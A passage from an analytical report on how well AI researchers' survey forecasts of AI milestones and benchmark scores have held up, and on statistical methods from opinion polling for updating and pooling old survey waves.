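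A panel without new members can therefore miss a large change in the field's opinion. Suppose its members' average forecast for HLMI falls from 40 years to 38, while newcomers, who now make up half the field, expect it in 25. The field's average has fallen from 40 years to 31.5, but the panel's has fallen by only two years. Recruiting newcomers would correct the current average, but comparisons over time would again mix changes of mind with changes in membership. The institute can avoid this by reporting returning members separately, as it did for the 264 people who answered both the first and eighth waves.

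## How dated survey forecasts compare with events

The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are still decades away, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. Respondents in the 2016 wave gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which was the likelier outcome under that forecast. The milestone forecasts are easier to check because many of their dates have passed and AI has reached some of the milestones early.

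### Eleven milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander listed the median dates respondents gave in 2016 and 2022 for the 32 original milestones and judged which ones AI had reached by 2023. The table gives these medians for eight of those milestones and adds three milestones that AI Impacts first asked about in 2023. A dash means the wave did not include the question. For 2023, Grace and colleagues give exact dates only for the slowest tasks, so "by 2028" and "by 2033" mark the latest year consistent with the aggregate forecast.

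| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | First achievement | Fair test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | by 2028 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals | Partly |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | 2025 | by 2028 | 2021 | Yes |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | by 2028 | 2023 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | by 2033 | Not by 2023; nothing confirmed since | Yes |
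| Fine-tune an open language model | — | — | by 2028 | Probably by the end of 2025 | Partly |
| Build a website that takes payments | — | — | by 2028 | No confirmed date | None |
| Produce a new song that passes for a given artist's | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 | No confirmed date | None |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 | November 2025, on the 2024 problems | Yes |
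| Write a novel good enough for the best-seller list | 2046 | 2032 | by 2033 | No confirmed date | None |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Arguably 2026 | Partly |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | — | — | 2050 | September–November 2026 | Yes |

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on which average is used. Alexander is impressed that the median forecast in 2016 was for AI to manage the history essay in 2023, exactly when he thinks it did. But that median comes only from respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. The aggregate forecast in Grace and colleagues' 2016 study, which includes both framings, was 2026.

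The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. The problems were already public, but the margin is large. The median forecast from the 2022 survey was therefore about a year and a half too late, and the one from the 2016 survey about 25 years too late.

For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further to improve it, the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that by the end of 2025 the best AI scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. One of the problems is to fine-tune the language model GPT-2, but the score covers only five of the seven. RE-Bench also supplies starting code, while the survey's milestone allows only a one-sentence description of the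 task.

Three milestones have no fair test. Today's AI agents can probably build a website that takes payments, but a fair test would need an agreed specification and a check that the payments were secure, and nobody seems to have published one. The song has to fool experienced listeners who know the artist, and copyright gives AI companies a reason not to try this in public. The novel only has to be good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, but making the list also depends on publicity and the author's name. A good enough AI novel might never appear there, and one might already have appeared under a human's name.

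Judges differ even where a test exists. Alexander marks speech transcription and making a video from a new angle as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in his table for 2022. Levermore (2023) scored the same 32 milestones in February 2023 and counted both of these as achieved, but did not count the history essay.

### Tasks that AI could already do

Alexander names three old tasks that AI Impacts kept in its later waves and that his judges thought AI had managed before the 2022 wave: playing poker, writing simple Python code, and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups. The median forecasts in the 2022 wave were 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two.

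Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so looked for a harder meaning in the question. Alexander tests this explanation with five other tasks, which AI could not do until ChatGPT was released, about four months after the survey closed. Respondents had no reason to think these were trick questions, yet their median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. He concludes that they were simply poor at judging how close AI was.

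The comparison is useful but not decisive. Most respondents did not work at OpenAI and could not have known what it was about to release. Pluribus's win also does not clearly settle the poker question, because it beat a handful of professionals at one table, while the main event of the World Series of Poker is a tournament with thousands of entrants. The Python forecast is harder to excuse, because in summer 2022 programmers could already buy AI tools that wrote such code.

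### The mathematics forecast

According to Todd, the 2024 wave's median date for solving a famous open problem was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the same month the report on that wave seems to have appeared. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of them.

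A second result followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, another of the seven problems, is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The median respondent had expected AI to achieve such a result in 2054, so it came about 28 years early, roughly two months after the forecast was published.

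A strict judge could say that the Riemann proof doesn't count, because the question describes an AI that receives a list of long-standing problems and solves one "without more input from humans", and Alpöge has described guiding Claude's approach for part of the work. But the survey asks about feasibility, and it would be odd to claim that an unaided solution is still decades away. Even if one took another ten years, the forecast of 2054 would be far too late.

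The respondents' main mistake seems to have been overestimating how long AI would take to get from competition problems to research. In 2023 they expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants by 2033 at the latest and to solve a famous open problem in 2050, at least 17 years later. The actual gap was about a year. Todd made a similar mistake, giving such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected original ideas to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

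One early arrival does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. If the chance of arrival follows a gamma curve with *k* = 1, a forecast made in December 2024 with a 50% date of 2054 implies a little under a 5% chance of arrival within two years. With 39 tasks on the list in 2023, one or two such early arrivals would be normal.

### Why early arrivals make forecasters look slow

Judging forecasts only by the surprises creates a selection problem. Suppose researchers forecast 100 tasks, each with a 50% date ten years away, and their probabilities are exactly right. If each unfinished task has the same constant chance of being done each year, AI will have done about 19 of them after three years. All 19 will have come at least seven years before their 50% date, and none of the other 81 will have reached that date. Anyone who scores only the finished tasks will conclude that the researchers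 expected progress to be much too slow, even though their probabilities were right.

Alexander scored the 2022 wave in 2023 and found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median respondent expected and none had come later. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date on the list was 2024.

His better argument rests on the respondents' own margins of error. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were sound, no more than about three of the 32 should have arrived that early. The excess is smaller without the three tasks that AI had already done, but at least five of the remaining 29 were still that early. ChatGPT accounts for most or all of these, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

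The remedy is to score every item whose forecast year has passed, whether or not AI has achieved it. Levermore's table makes this possible for 2016. He compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly done after six and a half, allowing the extra year because a "feasible" task may take a lab up to a year. Eight milestones had a 50% date within that period, and AI had achieved four of them:

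| Due by the cut-off | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|
| Poker | Yes |
| Grouping unfamiliar images | Yes |
| Sorting long lists of numbers | Yes |
| Answering simple factual questions | Yes |
| StarCraft 2 | No |
| Angry Birds | No |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | No |
| Folding laundry | No |

Four out of eight is close to what the forecasts implied. But AI had also achieved six milestones that respondents had not expected until 2026, so a list of only the achieved milestones would have made their forecasts look too late.

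Scoring only items that have come due ignores forecasts with distant dates. The mathematics question, for example, could not be scored until 2054. Levermore instead chose one date and scored all 32 milestones using the probability respondents gave that each would be achieved by then. He judged that AI had achieved 10, while the forecasts implied about 9.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so their general sense of the pace of AI was about right for those years.

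Respondents were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as they did. Levermore reads the results a little more favorably, because shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. He also rounded the respondents' probabilities down, which counted against them. But 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, so respondents had hardly tried to separate those tasks. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. Alexander found the same weakness in the 2022 wave, where the expected order of the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with what AI did.

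By December 2026 the median dates from the 2016 survey had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, but nobody seems to have published a new score for all of them. Six of the median dates from the 2022 survey had also passed. Alexander judged that AI had achieved four of those six milestones by 2023, two of them before the survey began. The other two, StarCraft and Angry Birds, have no confirmed result. This record reflects much less badly on the 2022 respondents than the count of nine to nothing, but six milestones are too few to be conclusive. By the end of 2027, 22 of the 2022 median dates will have passed.

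### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Newer surveys often ask what AI will score on a particular benchmark (a standard test) by a given date. These forecasts are easier to judge than forecasts of what will be feasible, but they can go out of date within weeks.

In the eighth wave of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR measures this as the time a human expert would need for tasks on which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other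 two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel's forecasts for two harder benchmarks aged just as badly. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, has published his own answers. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. He says both forecasts were higher than most, so most panelists were further off than he was.

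Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading how scores grow. When progress is steady, a score that rose from 2% to 4% can later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 10% to 12%. He had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again.

The selection problem affects these comparisons too. If AI has already exceeded a forecast for the end of 2026, we know the forecast was too low, but we can't confirm that one was too high until 31 December. Todd mentions one that may be too high, his forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by then. He also reports that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

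A survey in which every question falls due on the same day avoids the problem. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, answering between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's account of the results gives these figures for the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
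| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. It missed by a large margin only on Cybench. People can therefore forecast AI progress a year ahead reasonably well, at least on tests with a clear record of past scores.

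AI Digest recruited these respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a sample of AI researchers. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as the rest, so short timelines probably don't explain the group's success. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered in January had less far to extrapolate.

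Respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from stale information in the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

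### Poor forecasts and overtaken ones

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster overlooked evidence available when the survey was fielded, or because something happened later that few people could have foreseen. In both cases the forecast is no use as a current estimate, but only the first kind of error is a reason to trust the same forecasters less next time.

The 2022 forecast for simple Python code was already poor when respondents made it. The LEAP panel's forecast for FrontierMath also looks weak, because at least seven months earlier AI Digest's respondents had predicted a higher score for a date one year sooner.

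The forecast for the length of software tasks is a better example of a reasonable forecast that events overtook. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year would mean doubling about every seven months, which is not a cautious forecast. A single new model then achieved most of that increase in under three weeks. But a better forecast was possible, since Todd predicted six hours, which still seemed on track in October.

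The mathematics forecast is harder to classify. When the 2024 wave began, AI had never solved a famous open problem, and the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. The score rose to 24% late in the same month, probably after many people had answered. Respondents could have given more weight to how fast AI was improving at competition problems, but nobody had good evidence about how soon that progress would extend to research. Todd had argued publicly since March 2025 that AI might match humans at most work by 2030, yet he gave the result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The researchers' late date was probably a mistake that most well-informed people shared at the time.

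## Methods for updating an old survey and pooling waves

Someone who has only old waves can estimate what AI researchers expect now by adjusting the newest wave for the time that has passed or by combining several waves. Public opinion researchers have worked on both methods for decades, usually with far more data than AI surveys provide.

### Updating for what has not happened

The least that time does to a forecast is rule out the years that have gone by. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the old forecast gave to HLMI arriving by year *t*. If HLMI has not arrived by year *s*, the updated probability is

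*G*(*t*) = (*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*)).

The numerator is the old forecast's probability that HLMI would arrive between years *s* and *t*. The denominator is its probability that HLMI would not arrive by *s*.

In the 2023 wave, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year, the new 50% date is the year when the old curve reached 55%, because (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.50. The old curve reached 50% in 2047 and, as Adamczewski reports, 80% in 2110. A smooth curve through the published points reaches 55% in about 2052, which becomes the new 50% date.

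| HLMI by | Chance in the 2023 forecast | Chance if HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 11% |
| 2047 | 50% | 44% |
| 2052 | 55% | 50% |
| 2110 | 80% | 78% |

This calculation treats the aggregate as if it were one person's forecast. Updating each respondent first and then averaging gives a different answer. The invented respondents from earlier, Ana, Ben and Carl, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 8, 20 and 200 years respectively. After ten years without HLMI, applying the formula to their average gives a 25% chance for the next ten years, but updating each of them separately gives 32%. Updating the average reduces Ana's influence, because she had given HLMI a 58% chance of arriving in the ten years that passed, while updating separately gives all three the same influence as before.

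The first method suits a reader who wants a forecast and thinks that people who expected HLMI too early deserve less trust. The second is better for measuring staleness because it estimates what the same people would answer if they had learned only that HLMI had not arrived.

Both methods can only move dates later, because *G*(*t*) is never higher than *F*(*t*), so they cannot reflect news of faster progress. Updating the 2022 forecast this way in October 2023 would have given a date slightly later than 2060, while the researchers who answered that month gave 2047. Applying the formula to the 2023 forecast in December 2026 gives about 2051, which does not account for the mathematical problems that AI had solved in the preceding months.

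### Five ways to pool the waves

Pooling also uses the other waves. The table applies five rules to the 50% dates for HLMI from 2016 (2061), 2022 (2060) and 2023 (2047), as they stood in October 2023. The last two rules use invented parameters.

| Rule | Weight on 2016 | Weight on 2022 | Weight on 2023 | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest wave only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2047 |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2056 |
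| Weights by number of answers | 11% | 19% | 70% | 2051 |
| Weights that halve with every two years of age | 4% | 38% | 57% | 2053 |
| Model with drifting opinion and house effects | 6% | 32% | 62% | 2052 |

All five rules average calendar dates rather than expected waits, because the waits of 45, 38 and 24 years are counted from three different starting dates.

Different rules turn the same three results into dates nine years apart. Weighting the waves equally makes sense if researchers' opinion never changes and the waves have independent errors of about the same size. Weighting by number of answers makes sense if opinion never changes and random sampling is the only source of error. Using the latest wave alone is best if opinion changes quickly, or if every wave has the same house effect, which the older waves cannot correct.

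Weights that fall with age allow for changing opinion, but when every weight halves every two years, the ratio between any two weights stays the same. The rule therefore gives 2053 in both October 2023 and December 2026, with no sign that the estimate has become less reliable.

### Why sample size is the wrong weight

Weighting by sample size comes from a sound formula, in which each poll's weight is its precision, or one divided by the square of its standard error. Precision grows in proportion to the number of respondents. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, gives an example with two Australian polls, one with 1,400 respondents and 53% support for a party, and the other with 2,500 respondents and 50% support. The pooled result is 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls.

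The formula assumes that neither poll is biased. Jackman points out that if both are biased in the same direction, pooling them only increases confidence in a biased estimate.

Shared bias of this kind is common. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American polls from the last three weeks of 608 campaigns with the election results. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the pollsters' margins of error implied. Polls of the same election also tended to miss in the same direction, with an average shared error of about 2 points, which averaging the polls would not remove.

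Doubling the published margin of error does not work for every survey. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) endorses a reader's objection that a small, carefully designed random sample often has less total error than a huge sample of volunteers, even though the small sample's margin of error is wider.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated American adults by 17 percentage points, while a panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4. At one point the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports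 a similar result for India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was as accurate as a random sample of two people, and one with a median of 2,700 was as accurate as a random sample of nine.

Bradley and colleagues explain such failures with an exact formula for the error of a survey average:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ.

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people who answered, and σ measures how much opinions in the population vary. ρ, the important term, is the correlation between whether people respond and what they think. In a proper random sample ρ is close to zero. When it is not, the error depends on the share of the population that answered rather than on the number of answers.

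The formula suits ESPAI because the aggregate forecast for each year is an average of individual probabilities. If the population is the invited researchers, the square root depends only on the response rate. It is 1.94 for 2016 (a response rate of 21%), 2.21 for 2022 (17%) and 2.38 for 2023 (15%). If ρ and σ were the same in every wave, the 2023 wave would have slightly more bias than the 2022 wave, even though it had almost four times as many respondents.

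Even with a weak correlation of ρ = 0.05, the 2,778 respondents of 2023 would be only as informative as a random sample of about 70 people. Nobody knows the true ρ for ESPAI, since finding it requires the opinions of people who did not answer. It may well be smaller than 0.05, and the $50 payment may have reduced it. But the formula shows why 1,714 answers on HLMI should not automatically get almost four times the weight of 461.

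Suppose, for example, that sampling error is 2 years for the 461 answers of 2022, which implies about 1 year for the 1,714 answers of 2023. Suppose also that each wave has an independent house effect with a standard deviation of 6 years. The total variances are then 36 + 4 = 40 for 2022 and 36 + 1 = 37 for 2023. Ignoring any change in opinion, the right weights for the two waves are about 48% and 52%. Weighting by the number of answers would give 21% and 79%.

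### A model in which opinion drifts

Jackman modeled how opinion moved during the 2004 Australian election campaign, which a single average could not show. In his model, each poll result is the sum of the true level of support that day, the polling organization's house effect and sampling error. Support on any day equals support the day before plus a small random step. Engineers use the same method, the Kalman filter, to track moving objects from noisy signals. Older polls have less influence because opinion has had more time to change since they were taken, and the model quantifies how uncertain the estimate becomes between polls.

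The same idea works for ESPAI if each wave has a house effect of its own. Suppose that these house effects are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 years. Suppose also that the field's true 50% date drifts with a standard deviation of 5 years over one year. Random steps partly cancel, so the drift grows with the square root of time and reaches 10 years after four years. Both parameters are invented, and sampling error is small enough beside them to leave out. The calculation for the 2022 and 2023 waves then has four steps:

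1. After the 2022 wave, the estimate is 2060 with a variance of 6² = 36.
2. Over the next 14 months the estimate stays at 2060, but drift raises the variance to 36 + 25 × 14/12 ≈ 65.
3. The 2023 wave gives 2047 with a variance of 36. Its weight is 65 / (65 + 36) ≈ 0.64, so the estimate becomes 2060 − 0.64 × 13 ≈ 2052. The variance falls to about 23, which is a standard deviation of about 5 years.
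4. By December 2026, another 38 months of drift have raised the variance to 23 + 25 × 38/12 ≈ 102, a standard deviation of about 10 years.

The estimate is still 2052 at the end, but the 95% range has widened from roughly 2042–2061 to 2032–2071. This range describes uncertainty about what researchers believe, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

Adding the 2016 wave changes the result by less than half a year, because after six years of drift it provided little information by 2022.

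Other parameters give other answers:

| House effect (standard deviation) | Drift over one year | Estimate for October 2023 | Standard deviation then | Standard deviation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5 years | 2052 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 2048 | 2 years | 9 years |
| 12 years | 5 years | 2053 | 9 years | 13 years |
| 6 years | 2 years | 2053 | 4 years | 6 years |
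| 6 years | 10 years | 2050 | 5 years | 19 years |

The pooled date stays between 2048 and 2053, but the uncertainty in December 2026 varies by a factor of three, mainly because of the drift. For a reader using the survey three years later, how fast researchers change their minds therefore matters more than the exact weights.

The model also assumes that opinion is equally likely to move in either direction. Someone who has followed AI since 2023 has good reason to doubt this and could shift the estimate earlier, but they would have to use their own judgement, because the shift cannot be calculated from the old waves.

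Another strong assumption is that the house effects are independent. Jackman gave each organization one house effect for all its polls, because pollsters tend to keep their methods. AI Impacts has also kept most of its methods, so its waves probably share much of their house effect. If they share all of it, pooling adds nothing, and the model returns the latest wave's estimate of 2047, with a standard deviation of 6 years.

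### Combining differently worded questions

The model still needs a series of answers to the same question. Pollsters often drop a question after a few years, and political scientists have developed ways to join the short series that result.

*The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) describes a method that Stimson has used since the 1980s to measure how far Americans lean to the left or right on policy. His data cover 154 questions and 65 years, but two thirds of the combinations of question and year are empty. He compares each question only with itself, dividing its result in one year by its result in another, and then averages these ratios over all the questions available. A ratio of 1 means no change, however the pollster worded the question.

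To turn the ratios into a series, the algorithm sets the last year to 100 and works backward. If the ratios put the second-to-last year at 0.92 of the last year, the second-to-last year gets a value of 92. The algorithm then does the same from the first year forward and averages the two series.

Changes in the two main ESPAI forecasts can be compared using ratios of waits, where a wait is the number of years from the survey to the forecast date. Ratios of calendar years would be meaningless. Between 2022 and 2023 the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, a ratio of 0.63, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, a ratio of 0.65. The FAOL forecast moved more than three times as far in years, but the two waits fell by almost the same proportion. This suggests that both groups of respondents reacted to the same events in much the same way. The agreement may be partly luck, however,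 because from 2016 to 2022 the wait for HLMI fell (a ratio of 0.84) while the wait for FAOL rose (1.18).

Stimson also gives more weight to questions that move together, assuming they measure the same underlying opinion. Two waves are too few to calculate these weights, because each question has only one ratio and there is no pattern of movement to compare. Without the weights, the 32 narrow tasks would affect the result more than HLMI and FAOL just because there are more of them.

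A newer family of methods models individual respondents. *Estimating the Political Center* (McGann 2014) uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests. The theory assumes that each person has a position on a hidden scale and each question has a difficulty, and that the two together determine the answer. Questions of different difficulty can then inform the same estimate, even if pollsters never asked them in the same year.

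*Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion* (Claassen 2018) applied related models to support for democracy and tested them on held-back results. The best of the six models missed the true shares by 6 percentage points. Such models would do poorly on a similar test with ESPAI data. Any smooth model fitted only to the forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which were 2061 and 2060, would have predicted about 2060 for the 2023 survey, 13 years later than the actual result of 2047.

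Such models also need an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. *Modeling public opinion over time and space* (Kołczyńska, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 survey projects to follow trust in parliaments, parties and courts in 27 European countries over thirty years. Its model assumes that changes over time are real changes in trust, not changes in the questions or in how people interpret them. This is doubtful for AI surveys. AI Impacts kept the definition of HLMI, but a researcher who read "every task" in 2016 may have pictured different tasks from one who read it after using ChatGPT.

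### Reweighting and anchor questions

Analysts can remove some house effects before they pool anything. Reweighting corrects for a change in who answered. The analyst estimates the forecast separately for each group, *F*_*g*(*t*), and combines the groups with fixed population shares *W*_*g*:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *W*_*g* *F*_*g*(*t*).

In the invented survey described earlier, respondents with a first degree from Asia rose from 30% of the sample to 60%, and the date for HLMI moved twelve years earlier although nobody had changed their mind. Weighting the second wave so that the two groups have their original shares of 30% and 70% returns the forecast to 42 years and removes the false trend. But each North American answer then counts three and a half times as much as each Asian one, so the 100 answers are only as precise as about 73 equally weighted ones.

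Fixed shares suit a study of whether researchers have changed their forecasts, and current shares suit an estimate of what the field thinks now.

Reweighting corrects only for traits the analyst has measured, and only if respondents resemble non-respondents with the same traits. It failed badly in the vaccination surveys. Bradley and colleagues note that the Facebook survey did not weight by education, and even after weighting it had far too few people without a college degree. The US Census Bureau's survey did weight by education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points.

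Reweighting the 2023 ESPAI wave by region would change little. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher AI Impacts invited. If they made up 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of respondents. With a gap of 11 years between the regional forecasts, correcting this 6-point shortfall would move the HLMI date earlier by less than a year.

Surveyors can handle changes in wording with anchor questions, which they repeat word for word so that new versions can be compared with them. Suppose AI Impacts wanted to replace its definition of HLMI. It could give the old version to a random half of one wave's respondents and the new version to the other half. If the old version yielded 38 years and the new one 30, analysts could use both results to convert later ones. A result of 26 years in the next wave, which used only the new version, would correspond to 34 years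 on the old one if the old wording adds a fixed 8 years, or to about 33 if it lengthens the wait by a fixed proportion.

Each of the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues repeated in 2023 can serve as an anchor only until AI can do it, because respondents then have nothing left to forecast. Stimson faces a similar problem with questions about domestic communism, which American pollsters asked in the early 1950s and never again. As AI becomes able to do more of the original tasks, linking the waves will depend mostly on the broad questions about HLMI and FAOL.

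### What three or four waves can identify

The drift model needs to know how large the house effects are and how fast opinion moves. Three waves cannot separate the two. Two opposite explanations fit the HLMI dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047 about equally well:

- Opinion never changed, and the waves differ only through house effects with a standard deviation of about 8 years. The best estimate of what researchers believed is then the plain average, 2056.
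- The waves have no house effects, and opinion drifts by about 8.5 years over one year. The best estimate for October 2023 is then 2047.

Jackman had 66 polls from five organizations within four months, so he could compare organizations polling at the same time. He still needed the election result, 52.7% for the governing Coalition, as a fixed point. Without one, he writes, "the model unravels", because higher support and a bias in the polls produce the same numbers. Before an election, a pollster can instead assume that the organizations' biases cancel out, but that assumption would have been wrong in 2004, when the five underestimated the Coalition by 2.8 points on average.

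Election polls can be checked against the election result, but ESPAI has no such benchmark. The arrival of HLMI would show whether researchers had been right, but not whether the survey had measured their beliefs correctly. The closest substitute would be a small random sample of researchers whom the surveyors pursued until nearly all had answered. A few hundred such answers, collected alongside a normal wave, would directly measure the part of that wave's house effect caused by non-response, though they would not settle which question wording is best.

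More waves would help with the drift. *Modeling Public Opinion Over Time* (Kołczyńska and Bürkner, 2023) tested four kinds of trend model on simulated data, including the random walk that Jackman used. All four performed well, and all improved with more data. But the simulated data covered five survey projects over 25 years, with three questions in each survey, and no choice of trend model can make up for a series with only three observations.

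The HLMI result from December 2024 would be a fourth. With the original parameters, including it would reduce the model's standard deviation for December 2026 from 10 years to about 8, whatever date the result gave. A new wave fielded in December 2026 would reduce it to about 5. For someone who wants to know what researchers think today, a new wave is much more useful than better analysis of the old ones.

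Evidence from outside the model suggests that chance, the new venues and changes in wording explain little of the fall between 2022 and 2023, so independent house effects of 6 years are probably too large for these two waves. Two years seems closer, and with that value the estimate for October 2023 is 2048, almost the same as the estimate from the latest wave alone. The waves may still share a large bias, since the decision to weight the two framings equally affects all of them.

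### Choosing a method

For current opinion, the best simple choice is the latest wave, with its fielding date and a wide allowance for drift. In December 2026, this means quoting 2047 as the answer from October 2023 and adding that today's answer could easily differ by ten years or more. The published confidence interval cannot serve as that allowance because, as Adamczewski explains, it covers only the chance variation that comes from a limited number of respondents. The 2022 wave adds little unless the two waves had large and independent house effects, which the evidence does not suggest.

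Researchers who want to measure a trend should not pool waves, because pooling hides the change between them. An equally weighted running average would have fallen by only 4.5 years, from 2060.5 after the 2022 wave to 2056 after the 2023 wave, although the forecast itself fell by 13 years. They should instead show each wave separately, using the same question, analysis and population shares. Ratios of waits also help when the questions have very different time scales.

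Pooling is most useful for small subgroups, such as women or researchers with decades of experience. The safest way is to calculate how far the subgroup's forecast differs from everyone else's within each wave, then average these differences across waves. Drift and house effects that move the whole sample by the same amount cancel out. The remaining error is mostly sampling error, so weighting by sample size is about right here, though it usually isn't. The method assumes that the gap between the groups is stable across waves, which analysts should check first.

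*Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model* extends this idea by estimating all groups together, so that the estimate for a group with few answers in one year also uses data from similar groups and neighboring years. The paper applies this method to policy opinion in every US state from 1972 to 2012.

Pooling the ESPAI waves brings only a modest gain in precision, because the 2023 wave supplies most of the answers. If a subgroup makes up the same share of every wave, adding the 2022 answers on HLMI to those from 2023 reduces the standard error of its estimate by about 11%, and adding the 2016 answers as well reduces it by 16% in total. If the same share of the 2024 wave's 1,580 respondents answered the HLMI question as in 2023, combining that wave with those from 2022 and 2023 would reduce the standard error by about a quarter.

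## What outdated surveys do in policy documents

Few officials will adjust an old survey for drift before they use it. If a briefing paper includes a number without saying when respondents answered, they will probably take it as current.

### Six documents

Six documents from 2023 to 2026 show how writers handle the age of ESPAI and the 2019 survey. Three come from policy bodies. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, prepared the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* in October 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* in 2025. RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* in April 2026.

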